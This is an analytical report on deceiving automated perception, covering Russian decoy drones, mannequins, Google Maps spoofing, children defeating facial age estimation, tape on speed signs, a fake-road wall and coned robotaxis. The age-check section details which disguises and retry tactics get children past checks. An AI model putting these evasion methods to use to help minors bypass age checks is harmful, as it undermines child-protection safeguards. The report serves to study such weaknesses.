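Since 2024 Russia has mixed decoys into its long-range drone attacks on Ukraine. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a device that makes their radar echo resemble that of the Shahed, the armed drone that Russia launches in large numbers. According to media reports he cites, half of the drones in these attacks are decoys.

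The deception starts with the radar, which correctly measures an echo that no longer shows what kind of drone produced it. The air-defence crew, or any software that sorts radar tracks for them, then treats a foam decoy as a threat. Ryan and Singer say that Russia uses such decoys almost every night to overload the defences and confuse the people directing them about which targets are real.

Haun's reasoning about bombs also applies to defence. The crew may know that many of the drones are fake and still have good reason to fire. Suppose that half are decoys and that an armed drone does $2 million of damage on average if it gets through. Letting an unidentified drone pass then costs an average of $1 million, so firing a $500,000 missile at it makes sense, even though half the missiles will hit decoys.

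Decoys also use up a defender's stock of interceptors. In an invented example, a defender with 60 interceptors faces 50 armed drones and 50 decoys, and every shot hits. A crew that can tell them apart destroys all 50 armed drones and has ten interceptors left. A crew that can't will hit about 30 of each, and about 20 armed drones will get through. Decoys can therefore help to destroy a target such as a power station even though they carry no explosives.

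Ukraine's published interception rates don't measure how well decoy drones work. Russia launched more than 1,900 drones between 22 and 28 November, and Ukraine neutralised nearly 1,600 of them, according to Ukrainian General Staff figures summarised by the news site Центр журналистских расследований in *На этой неделе ПВО обезвредила 83% дронов РФ, которые атаковали Украину* (2026). That total combines decoys with armed drones, so a decoy that draws an interceptor counts as a success for the defence. The General Staff also lists the Gerbera with the attack drones and calls only the Parodiya an imitation. If some Gerberas carry explosives, a crew can't safely ignore one even after identifying it.

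### What each wasted shot costs

Maurin says the decoy drones cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine has since developed much cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone. The table compares the cost of 100 decoys at $10,000 each with the cost of firing one interceptor at each decoy. It shows this for the Sting and for a Western interceptor at $500,000, which is in the lower part of Maurin's range.

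| | Interceptor at $500,000 | Interceptor at $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's cost for 100 decoys | $1 million | $1 million |
| Defender's cost for 100 shots | $50 million | $250,000 |
| Defender's cost per dollar the attacker spends | $50 | $0.25 |

The defender spends 50 times as much as the attacker when it uses the expensive missile, but only a quarter as much when it uses the cheap drone. In the second case, the decoy is a poor way to drain the defender's budget.

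Decoys don't each draw exactly one shot, since crews ignore some and miss others. If a decoy costs *D*, an interceptor costs *I* and each decoy draws *s* shots on average, the two sides spend the same when *s* = *D*/*I*. Against the $500,000 missile, *s* is 0.02, so the attacker breaks even if only one decoy in 50 draws a shot. Against the $2,500 drone, each decoy would have to draw four shots on average, which would happen if only one interceptor in four hit and the defender kept firing until one did. Maurin gives $10,000 as the most a decoy costs, so the attacker's position is somewhat better than the table suggests.

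Cheap interceptors also have to be fast enough to catch their targets. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May 2026. Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine intercepted fell. In one week of late November, Ukraine shot down 77% of the jet-powered drones and neutralised 91% of the others (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). A decoy as fast as the jet drones could force the defender back to expensive missiles, though it would also cost more to build.

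### Mannequins by the roadside

In early November 2026, the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published footage of mannequins in military clothing along roads in Russian-occupied Ukraine, imitating the mobile teams that Russia uses to shoot down drones. The channel's analysts thought the mannequins were "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones" that find and attack targets by themselves (Militarnyi, *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions*, 2026).

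A mannequin seems well suited to that purpose because it has the outline and clothing of a soldier, and software that judges single images may need little more. A person watching the video could notice that the team never moves. However, Ukrainian drone crews had been attacking real teams of this kind since at least May, so the Russians may have wanted to mislead human operators as well. The analysts were guessing at the purpose from pictures, and nobody has reported that a mannequin fooled a drone or its operator. As with the striped trucks, the use has been observed but its effect is unknown.

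In the same week, Lenta.ru's *Российский военный спасся от десятков дронов ВСУ благодаря одному предмету* (2026) repeated a report from the Russian state news agency TASS, in which a commander says a mannequin helped a soldier survive an attack by more than 30 Ukrainian drones. If the story is true, the mannequin probably misled human pilots, who still fly most drones at the front. But the story comes from one commander and has not been independently confirmed, and the soldier might have survived without the mannequin.

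### Maurin's case for deceiving the software

Édouard Maurin wants armies to deliberately try to fool the software. He served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and later founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he would profit if armies took his advice.

Maurin argues that drones and other sensors now monitor the battlefield so closely that soldiers can no longer rely on hiding while they move. He says they should instead give the enemy false things to find, which should mislead both the enemy's commander and the "entire automated chain of sensing, classification, and decision" that supplies the commander with targets. He would judge a decoy by whether the enemy spends more on attacking it than it cost and whether it lets real troops move more freely.

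Under US doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarise it, deception should instead target the thinking of an enemy decision maker, and sensors are normally only a way to get false information to that person. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* similarly describes physical decoys as a way to mislead human analysts. The two approaches lead to the same decoy when an analyst checks every target. They differ when a drone selects and attacks a target by itself, because the software's classification is then the decision, and no person is left to persuade or to become suspicious. Ryan and Singer expect armies to target algorithms as well as people from now on.

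Maurin's own evidence comes from deceiving people. In January 2025 he made a fake radio call, pretending to be in a trench whose status his side did not know. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed the two Russian soldiers who held the trench coming out to check, apparently with a prisoner. He writes, "The effect on automated classifiers is my proposal, not an observed result", and adds that not every targeting chain is automated.

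He also expects any success to be brief, because developers can retrain the software on known fakes, as they can on striped trucks. He suggests, again as a hypothesis, that even a decoy the software rejects might use up an analyst's attention or some of the classifier's capacity. The effect on the analyst seems more plausible, because software can usually process one more object with very little extra computation, whereas an analyst who has to examine 40 inflatable tanks has less time for the real one.

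A classifier trained to dismiss inflatable launchers may also dismiss real launchers that resemble them, a drawback of training against decoys that Maurin does not discuss. Developers face the same trade-off when they set a confidence threshold. An army with well-known decoys could therefore still benefit from them even if nobody fired at one again, because its real launchers might be mistaken for decoys.

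### A traffic jam in a handcart

The clearest case of a decoy that fooled software comes from civilian life. In early 2020 the artist Simon Weckert, who also made the camouflage shirt, pulled a handcart of 99 second-hand phones running Google Maps through the streets of Berlin. The service showed a traffic jam and changed its directions in response, according to The New Daily's *Berlin artist uses handcart full of smartphones to trick Google Maps* (2020). The Japan Media Arts Festival's award page for the work, *Google Maps Hacks*, describes how an open street could turn from green to red on the map and send drivers another way.

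Google Maps infers traffic from the movements of phones, not from street cameras, and many phones moving slowly along a road usually mean many slow cars. Weckert produced the same signal with phones alone, and the software marked the road red without anyone having to approve it. The map then misled any driver who trusted it, although anyone standing on the pavement could see that there was no jam.

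Most of the evidence comes from Weckert himself, who filmed the walk and posted the video as proof. A writer for Android Authority visited his studio to check that the stunt was real, and Weckert explained how he had done it. The video is good evidence that the map changed at least once, but it doesn't show how many drivers took another route or how many earlier attempts failed.

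## Disguise: make-up, masks and costumes at identity and age checks

Someone who wears a disguise to an identity or age check wants the software to find their face but misjudge their identity or age, whereas a person who wears face paint to avoid surveillance cameras wants it to miss their face. The disguise also changes how a person who is present appears, while Weckert's phones made Google Maps register cars that weren't there.

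### Matching a face and estimating an age

Face recognition software turns a photograph into a list of numbers that describes the face, then measures how close that list is to one made from an earlier photograph. A phone compares its user with a single stored face, so an impostor has to resemble that person closely to unlock it. A police system may compare a passer-by with thousands of faces.

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains that facial age estimation software again turns the face into numbers, which a model trained on faces of known ages converts into an estimated age. The website compares this estimate with its age limit. There is no earlier photograph to match, so a child who wants to get in doesn't need to look like a particular person. Any change that pushes the estimate over the limit is enough.

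How much a disguise helps a child pass an age check depends on how close the child is to the age limit. According to POST, the supplier Yoti reports an average error of 1.2 years for children aged 6 to 12. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is about 1.5 years. With a limit of 13, a child who has just turned 12 would then pass about 25% of the time without a disguise, and a child who has just turned 9 would pass about 0.4% of the time. A disguise that adds one year to every estimate would raise the 12-year-old's chance to 50%, but the 9-year-old's to only about 2%.

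Errors are larger at higher age limits. According to POST, even the best systems are wrong by about 2.5 years on average around the ages of 16 to 18. On the same assumptions, a 15-year-old would pass a limit of 16 about 37% of the time without trying to deceive anyone. The UK government plans to apply that limit to some social media from spring 2027.

Websites can guard against disguise by setting a "challenge age" above the legal limit. For a limit of 18 they commonly use 25, so a 17-year-old has to look eight years older than they are, instead of one. Adults who look younger than 25 have to prove their age in another way. A margin like this is harder to use when the limit is 13. A challenge age of 16 would stop most 12-year-olds, but it would also turn away most 13- and 14-year-olds, many of whom have no identity document to show instead.

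### Moulded fingers, masks and tests for a living person

People deceived identity checks long before websites began estimating ages. In 2002 the cryptographer Tsutomu Matsumoto and his colleagues in Japan showed that moulded fake fingers could get past eleven fingerprint readers. In 2013 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, unlocked a new iPhone with a copied fingerprint within days of its release. In 2017 the Vietnamese security company Bkav said it had unlocked an iPhone with a mask of its owner's face.

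These attacks took some skill, and the attacker needed a copy of a particular person's finger or face. Suppliers responded with liveness detection, which looks for signs of a living person at the sensor, and with tests against artefacts, which now have an ISO standard. A mould that worked in 2002 may well fail on a reader sold today, but the protection depends on the product and on whether it is switched on. Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator, found in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) that some services had left out recommended steps such as liveness detection or a challenge age.

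Liveness detection helps at an age check if a child holds up a photograph of an adult. Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation spoof, VPN bypass claims called into question* reports that the head of Privately, defending his company's age estimation product, said its liveness checks made a bypass by photo highly unlikely. But even a perfect liveness check wouldn't stop a child with a drawn-on moustache, because a living child is in front of the camera. The software would have to recognise the moustache as fake or give it less weight.

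### The 12-year-old who passed as 15

The best-known disguise of this kind appears in *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a report by the British charity Internet Matters on the law that requires online services to protect children. A mother said she had caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache on his face, and that "it verified him as 15 years old".

This is a single eyewitness account. The mother had no obvious reason to invent it, and Internet Matters adds that children reported the trick working in several cases, though it doesn't say how many. The published quotation doesn't include the website's name or the age the software gave the boy without the moustache. The missing age matters more, because another 12-year-old boy told the researchers that a facial check had also judged him to be 15, and he described no disguise.

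The report's survey covered 1,270 UK children aged 9 to 16 and their parents between 15 September and 1 October 2025, about two months after the law's main protections for children took effect. A parent answered first and then handed the questionnaire to the child. Internet Matters weighted the answers to match the population, and in February 2026 it held seven online focus groups with a total of 23 children and 21 parents. The moustache story apparently comes from one of these groups rather than the survey.

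In the survey, 46% of the children thought age checks were easy to get past and 17% thought they were difficult. Among those aged 13 and over, 52% thought they were easy. Of the children surveyed, 32% said they had got round a check in the previous two months. The most common method was giving a false birth date, which 13% of all the children had done, followed by using someone else's login, at 9%. The published list of methods does not include drawn facial hair. The closest method listed is using a random photograph to pass a facial age check, at 3%.

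Press accounts ran these findings together. Farrant, in *Children are drawing moustaches on their faces to fool online age checks*, wrote that a third of children had bypassed checks, "some by drawing fake moustaches", but the survey did not count how many had used that method. Internet Matters' own summary encouraged this reading by mentioning drawn facial hair in the same sentence as the 32%. ArcaMax's *Children can evade online age checks with fake mustache, study shows* reported that about half of the checks were easy to get round. In fact, 46% of children thought that checks were easy to get round, including some who had never tried.

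### How many children use a disguise

BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a larger survey commissioned by the UK government, did count disguises. It surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. Of these, 39% said they had got round an age check at some time, and another 14% said they had tried and failed.

Most of this did not involve faces. Of all the children, 24% had got past a check by posing as someone old enough. Of those, 45% had given a false birth date, 11% had used a parent's or relative's identity details, and 6% had used altered images or disguises. That last group is about 1.4% of all the children, or one in 70. The share who used physical disguises is lower still, because the category also includes edited pictures.

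The figure is low partly because few children had any use for a disguise. Only 26% had ever faced a facial age check, while more than half had been given a tick box or asked for their date of birth. If everyone who used an altered image or disguise was trying to pass a facial check, they made up about one in 18 of the children who had faced such a check. More children may try disguises as websites replace birth-date forms with facial checks.

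The surveys disagree about how common evasion is. Only 5% of children in Ofcom's own research said they had bypassed an age gate, although 16% thought they could, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. Some of the gap probably comes from the questions. BMG Research counted the boxes children ticked when asked whether they had ever got round a check, whereas Internet Matters asked about the last two months. The surveys also covered different age ranges. All of these figures depend on children admitting to something they weren't supposed to do, in many cases on a device a parent had just handed them. Ofcom concluded in July 2026 that circumvention "appears low" but acknowledged that children may not report all of it.

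### What a drawn moustache does to the estimate

None of the surveys tested whether disguises work. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) did, using photographs of children from three public collections. The researchers digitally added simple drawn facial hair or make-up to the photographs and ran seven models on each one with and without the addition. Five of the models had been trained to estimate ages or age groups, and the other two were general-purpose models that the researchers asked for the person's age.

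The researchers used a limit of 13 and counted "flips". A flip occurs when a model correctly judges a child to be under 13 in the original photograph but 13 or older in the altered one:

flip rate = (children judged under 13 before and 13 or over after) ÷ (children judged under 13 before)

Drawn beard stubble flipped 20.8% of the correct decisions, averaged over all the models and collections, and raised the estimated age by 2.9 years. The share flipped ranged from almost none to about 61%, depending on the model and the collection. A drawn moustache flipped only 2.5% and raised the average estimate by about a month.

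Stubble probably works for the same reason that paint could hide a truck from software that had learned to rely on colour. Facial hair is a good sign of adulthood in ordinary photographs, where nobody is trying to look older, so a model trained on them is likely to rely on it. As Sarridis and colleagues point out, facial hair is connected with age, unlike many of the accidental cues that models pick up, but it is also easy to fake.

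The moustache's small effect casts doubt on the popular reading of the mother's story. Before any alteration, the models already judged about 12% of the children to be 13 or older. The drawn moustache flipped some children over the limit and about as many back under it, so the share who passed hardly changed. Sarridis and colleagues also used an image generator to make a more realistic moustache, which flipped 15.7%. The table converts these averages into rough numbers for 1,000 children under 13.

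| | Simple drawn moustache | Realistic moustache |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without the moustache | 121 | 121 |
| Passed only with the moustache | 22 | 138 |
| Total who passed while wearing it | about 121 | 242 |

About four in five of the children who passed with the simple moustache would have passed without it, while more than half of those who passed with the realistic one did so because of it. Which result is closer to the boy's case depends on how well he drew his moustache and on the website's software, which may have been quite different from these models.

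He was also 12, and many of the children in the photographs were much younger, so he was more likely than most of them to pass with or without help. An estimate of 15 is still some way above his age. On the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, about 2% of children who have just turned 12 would get 15 or more with no disguise, rising to about 9% of those about to turn 13. Those chances are small for one boy, but Ofcom counted more than 69 million age checks of all kinds on 32 services in the second half of 2025. With so many checks, some children will pass wearing a moustache when they would have passed without it.

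The experiment therefore supports the general claim that crude facial hair can defeat age-estimation models, but it is still uncertain whether the moustache did so in the most famous case. The mother could have found out by having her son wash his face and repeat the check.

Sarridis and colleagues added make-up to photographs rather than to children's faces, where real make-up would smudge, catch the light and move with the face. They also tested the models alone, whereas a deployed system may also look at a child's account activity. They say it remains an open question whether the errors would get a child past a complete system.

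The researchers also tried a remedy that left each model unchanged. They trained a small additional classifier on the model's output, using some altered faces. When altered faces made up just 1% of the examples of children, the classifier trained with the best method rejected at least 89% of the children under every alteration, whichever model it was used with. For the most vulnerable model, it rejected 93% under the worst alteration, compared with 59% after ordinary training on the same images. Training this classifier is much less work than retraining a drone on thousands of images of painted trucks. However, the researchers tested it on the same four alterations used in training, so the result doesn't show how well it would work against other disguises.

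### How children find the tricks

On 10 December 2025, Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms. Over the next few months, Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues held five focus groups with 15 children aged 12 to 16 for *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) and asked how they had responded to the ban. Many hadn't needed a trick, because the platform never checked them or soon restored their accounts. Others had given a false age or asked someone older to do the face scan.

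Some of the stories involved disguise. A 12-year-old girl said someone had worn a Santa beard, adding, "And that worked." A 14-year-old boy said he had tried to look as old as possible for a scan and had passed. When the researcher asked how, he answered, "I don't even know, looking serious". He had changed several things at once, so he couldn't have known which of them, if any, mattered.

The children got these ideas by experimenting, from friends and rumours, and by searching online. A 15-year-old boy had heard from a friend and from people online that software takes anyone with facial hair for an adult. The results for the drawn moustache show that this is an exaggeration, but it is close to a real weakness, and he didn't need to know how a model learns to pick it up. BMG Research found the same sources in its larger sample, although it asked about every way of getting round a check, not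 just disguises. Of the children who had succeeded, 59% had learned how from friends, 21% had worked it out themselves and 18% had learned from online videos.

Age checks are unusually easy to experiment on because a child at home gets an answer within seconds and can often try again. The eight Marines in the Squad X game, by contrast, apparently had one attempt each at touching the robot. A 12-year-old girl told Internet Matters that whenever the software classed her as too young to stream live video, the platform banned her for ten minutes and then let her back. If an undisguised child has a 12% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 47% chance of passing at least once. The real figure would be lower because repeated scans of the same face tend to give similar results. Limiting attempts would reduce the chance further, with or without a disguise.

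Repeated attempts also create false beliefs. A child who fails four times and then passes in a costume beard will naturally credit the beard, and will tell friends about it without mentioning the failures. The rumours that reach other children therefore mix tricks that work with tricks that happened to coincide with a lucky estimate. Being wrong matters little to the children, because a useless disguise wastes only a few minutes. To find out which rumours are true, a developer would need to run the kind of comparison that Sarridis and colleagues did.

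The children also knew that the checks relied on birth dates and selfies, not on human inspection. Nansen and colleagues note that a disguise could therefore succeed even if it would look absurd to a person. A shop assistant would notice if a customer tried to buy alcohol in a Santa beard, but a website that checks ages automatically has no operator to notice the disguise. A human operator would probably also have caught the Marines in their box.

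A sample of fifteen middle-class children from Australian cities can't show how common these tricks are, and teenagers may exaggerate in front of their friends. Several of the stories are second-hand, including the one about the Santa beard. The study is much better evidence of how the tricks spread than of how well they work. It also notes that, before the ban took effect, news reports had named disguises as a likely way round it, so the platforms had time to test for them.

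## Vehicles misled by tape, painted scenes and traffic cones

People have misled vehicles by altering a road sign, changing the view ahead and, in San Francisco, putting a traffic cone on the car's bonnet. These stunts worked for different reasons, though news reports often treat them all as examples of poor perception. Tape on a sign made a camera misread a number, and a picture of a road kept a car from detecting a wall. The cone may have stopped cars even though they detected it correctly.

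### A 35 mph sign read as 85

In February 2020 the security company McAfee published 18 months of research on misleading car cameras. Its researchers stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla's camera read the limit as 85 mph. In a further test with cruise control on, the car began to speed up towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed.

The researchers tested a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with a Mobileye camera system that used the EyeQ3 chip. Misreading the sign did not change the car's speed by itself. The misread limit appeared on the driver's display, and it became the target speed for cruise control only if the driver had switched cruise control on in a particular way. The car then accelerated towards that speed, apparently without any check on whether 85 mph made sense for that road.

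The researchers first computed stickers that fooled their own image classifier, which was connected to a webcam. The same stickers fooled the Tesla's camera almost at once, so the researchers removed them one by one to see when the effect would stop, and ended up with a single piece of tape. Their own classifier had kept reading signs correctly when they covered part of a sign or put stickers on it at random, so the commercial camera was easier to fool than the laboratory model. Anyone with a roll of tape could have found the trick by accident, but experts found it by starting from computed stickers.

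McAfee measured this effect on a real car, which is rare for sign attacks. Wang and colleagues later tried computed sign attacks on commercial cars, and most had no effect. McAfee reported that the misreading was highly repeatable and published a table of its tests. The company sells security products, so it gains from alarming results, but it also called the work "highly academic".

Mobileye replied that such a change can fool human drivers too, and that it had designed the system to assist a driver, not to drive (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, Bloomberg). McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not realise it had been altered, which gives some support to the comparison with human drivers. But people can miss the tape without reading the number as 85, and McAfee does not say what they thought the limit was. A driver who did misread the number would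 probably also doubt it on a road with a 35 mph limit.

The argument about assistance is stronger, because the driver is part of the fielded system and in this test the driver braked. But it holds only if the driver is paying attention, and it doesn't apply to driverless cars. Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's research team, told Beene that attackers were unlikely to bother with the trick "until we have truly autonomous vehicles". Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now operates in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Mobileye had said that autonomous vehicles would check their cameras against other data, such as maps, and a map with the correct speed limit would expose this trick.

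Neither Tesla nor Mobileye told McAfee of any plan to fix the older cameras. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's systems in 2016, and in 2020 its newest cars did not appear to read speed signs. McAfee also failed to fool a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, though it called its testing very limited. The weakness probably disappeared from the roads only as people replaced their cars. Signs with written commands exploit a different weakness and can mislead general-purpose AI models that read text.

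Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, told Beene that an attacker doesn't have to get into a car's software because "you just have to access the world that we're in". She wanted autonomous cars to pass a "vision test" before they were allowed on the road.

### The wall that looked like a road

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer with a large YouTube following, put a foam wall across a road and covered it with a giant photograph of the road behind it. PetaPixel's *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* (2025) corrects the usual description of the wall as painted. A Tesla Model Y running Autopilot, the company's basic driver-assistance software, drove through it at about 40 mph. A Lexus test vehicle with lidar, lent by the lidar maker Luminar, stopped in front of it.

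The Tesla used only cameras, so its software had to work out distances from images, and a photograph of an open road has many of the visual cues of a real one. Lidar measures the distance to a surface regardless of what is printed on it. Rober gave this explanation in Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*, and added that a person would notice small inconsistencies in the picture. A camera system could in principle detect them too, because nearby objects in a real scene shift against distant ones as a car approaches, while everything in a flat photograph keeps its relative position.

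Within days, critics accused Rober of faking the video. Hawkins went through their claims in a Verge article, *Mark Rober’s Tesla video was more than a little weird*. Some viewers thought Autopilot had been off. Rober then released unedited footage showing that Autopilot was on a few seconds before the crash but switched off just before impact. According to Futurism, Rober said it switched off 17 frames before the car hit the wall and that he had not touched the pedals.

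Those 17 frames can't explain the crash. At 24 frames a second, the slowest common rate for video, they last about 0.7 seconds, in which a car at 40 mph covers roughly 13 metres. Stopping from that speed takes about 20 metres even with hard braking, so it was already too late for Autopilot to stop the car. Autopilot was also known to disengage late. In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, found 16 crashes in which it had disengaged less than a second before impact. NHTSA found no evidence that Tesla intended this to avoid blame.

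Other objections do limit what the video shows. Rober switched on Autopilot at 39 mph in the published video and at 42 mph in the unedited footage, which suggests that he filmed more than one run. He did not say how many. Luminar promoted the video on its website before taking it down, although Rober said the company had not paid him. Hawkins also objects that the video's title asked whether one could fool a self-driving car, when neither vehicle was self-driving.

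Tesla's supporters complained most that Rober had used Autopilot, which they considered old, instead of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced system, which also requires an attentive driver. Hawkins replied that FSD uses the same cameras and might have made the same mistake. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, tested this later that month with a similar wall (Dnistran, 2025, *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall*).

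| Test | Vehicle | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rober | Tesla Model Y | Autopilot | Drove through the wall |
| Rober | Lexus with lidar | Luminar's test system | Stopped |
| Paul | Tesla Model Y, older computer (HW3) | FSD 12.5.4.2 | Did not detect the wall; the driver braked every time |
| Paul | Tesla Cybertruck, newer computer and cameras (HW4) | FSD 13.2.8 | Stopped every time |

Paul's older car failed with FSD on, so Rober's choice of software does not fully explain his result. The Cybertruck's success shows that a car can detect such a wall without lidar, but the cameras, the computer and the software had all changed, so it is unclear which improvement was responsible. The light was also different, because Paul made the Cybertruck runs in the evening, according to MotorBiscuit. This could matter, because Tangermann's *Someone Else Tested Whether a Tesla Will Really Crash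 Into a Wall* reports Paul's description of the Model Y beginning to register its own shadow on the wall when it got very close. Driving both vehicles at the wall at the same time of day would have removed that doubt.

Rober also tested the cars in heavy rain and fog, which drivers meet far more often than a wall painted to look like a road. The Tesla struggled to detect a mannequin that the Lexus stopped for. The year before, NHTSA had opened an investigation into crashes involving FSD in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. The painted wall is an extreme case of the problem NHTSA was already investigating, which is how a car that relies on cameras behaves when the image doesn't show the obstacle.

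### Cones on robotaxis

In the summer of 2023, a group of anonymous activists called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of empty robotaxis in San Francisco. The cars belonged to Waymo and to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The group opposed using the city as a testing ground, and its protest began before state regulators voted on whether the companies could carry paying passengers at all hours.

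The activists' own video was weak evidence because its clips lasted only two or three seconds, and SFist (2023) at first doubted that the trick worked. A reporter for the US public broadcaster NPR then watched the activists do it, for a story KQED published as *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. The car's side lights began to flash and it stayed where it was. The story attributes dozens of such incidents to the group over a few months. LAist's version, *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars*, includes the reporter's own photograph of a Waymo with a cone on it. Cones almost certainly stopped cars, but nobody has published a count of the cars that drove off despite a cone.

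The Drive's *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones* reports that Waymo called the protest vandalism, said it would notify the police, and said the activists' "understanding of how AVs operate" was incorrect, without saying what was incorrect. Cruise told Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, that the protest had little effect on its fleet. That is plausible, since the two companies together had up to about 400 cars on the streets at night. A few dozen stoppages over several months would hardly reduce the service, though each could block a street.

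The regulators approved round-the-clock service in August 2023 by three votes to one. Later that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made Cruise halve its fleet because a Cruise car had collided with a fire engine, not because of the cones.

Protesters can also take robotaxis out of service without deceiving them. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo withdrew its cars from downtown Los Angeles in June 2025 after people vandalised and burned several during protests. Putting a cone on a car is milder sabotage, since anyone can undo it by lifting the cone off.

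### Did the cars misperceive anything?

Perception arguably worked, because the sensors detected the object on the car and the car stayed put. A human driver would also stop if a stranger put a cone on the bonnet, but would then get out and remove it. On this view, the cars remained stuck because they couldn't remove the cone themselves and the companies had no one nearby to do it.

But perceiving a scene also involves interpreting the objects detected in it. A cone on a road usually means that the way ahead is closed, though a cone on a car's bonnet does not. The software may have detected the cone correctly and misinterpreted it as an obstacle or a closed lane in front of the car. Alternatively, the car may have stopped because the cone blocked a sensor's view. Neither company answered NPR's questions about why cones disabled its cars, and both avoided confirming to reporters that they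 did. The cars' records would probably show why they stopped, but outsiders have not seen them.

The explanations call for different repairs. If the car mistook a cone on itself for a cone on the road, developers could train its recogniser to tell them apart. If it was following a rule to stay put whenever something is on it, they would have to weaken the rule or send staff more quickly. Under this report's definition, coning counts as deception in either case if the car acts wrongly, which depends on what the company wanted it to do. A cautious engineer might choose to have the car stay put until someone has checked it, and a prankster can exploit that choice because it is sensible.

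Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, found that harmless objects by the road could make autonomous-driving software halt or swerve. He told NPR that developers program cars to be as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be serious, and that a car may then not drive normally even when it is safe to. Wan studied open-source software, so his findings support this general explanation but don't establish what happened inside a Waymo or Cruise car.

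### The price of caution

A simple calculation shows why a careful car is easy to stop. Let *p* be the probability that something ahead is a real hazard, *H* the average cost of driving into it and *S* the cost of stopping for nothing. Driving on costs *pH* on average, and stopping costs (1 − *p*)*S*. Stopping is therefore cheaper whenever

*p* > *S* ÷ (*S* + *H*)

Suppose hitting a hazard costs $1 million and a needless stop costs $100. The car should stop whenever the probability of a hazard is above about 1 in 10,000. Even if the software estimates a 99.9% probability that the way is clear, driving on costs an average of $1,000, ten times the cost of stopping.

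A prankster therefore only has to lower the software's confidence slightly, not make it detect a hazard. The deceptions with McAfee's tape and Rober's wall were harder, because each had to make the car act on a false reading of the scene.

The company could make cones less effective by having its cars stop only when the probability of hitting a real worker or barrier is above 1 in 100. The cars would then also drive on when that probability was 1 in 200, at an average cost of $5,000 each time.

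Extra caution against the other tricks has the opposite drawback. A car that stopped whenever its camera and lidar disagreed would not hit a disguised wall, but it would also stop whenever spray or steam interfered with one of the sensors. A car that followed the lower limit whenever a sign and its map differed would not have accelerated towards 85 mph, but it would slow down for any sign showing a falsely low limit. If it used the map's limit instead, it would miss temporary limits at roadworks.

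Stopping can also be dangerous, in which case a needless stop costs far more than $100. According to Taylor, San Francisco's fire chief told the Washington Post in 2023 that her department had logged 66 incidents with robotaxis since May 2022 and that some cars had blocked fire engines.

Developers can ease the trade-off in two ways. Better recognition separates hazards from harmless objects, so fewer cases are in doubt. Remote staff who can look through a car's cameras and release it within a minute or two shorten needless stops, which lets the company keep its cars cautious. Both measures cost money, and developers must still choose a threshold for stopping.

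### What happened when cars were less cautious

The best evidence for this trade-off is in the recall reports that Waymo wrote and filed with NHTSA. The reports are one-sided about how safe its cars are, but the faults Waymo admits in them are credible because it had strong reason to play them down.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a feature designed to keep Waymo's cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025, some cars that had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing moved off too soon because the software calculated that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature had existed before without causing this behaviour, but a new method for predicting what other road users would do led the software to flag obstruction where it hadn't before.

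The cars received 12 citations, but nobody was hurt. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most known violations happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

In 2023, people had complained that robotaxis blocked buses and fire engines. The recall report doesn't connect the feature to those complaints, but it shows how a fix for excessive stopping can keep a car from stopping when it should. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns another case of too little caution, in which a Waymo on a faster road might slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

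On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones that closed off a freeway lane in the San Francisco Bay Area and entered a construction zone. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) gives two possible causes. The software may have prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over avoiding the construction, or it may have failed to recognise the construction zone. As with coning, the fault could lie in the rule or in the recogniser. Waymo's update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The company also gave its remote staff more ability to help.

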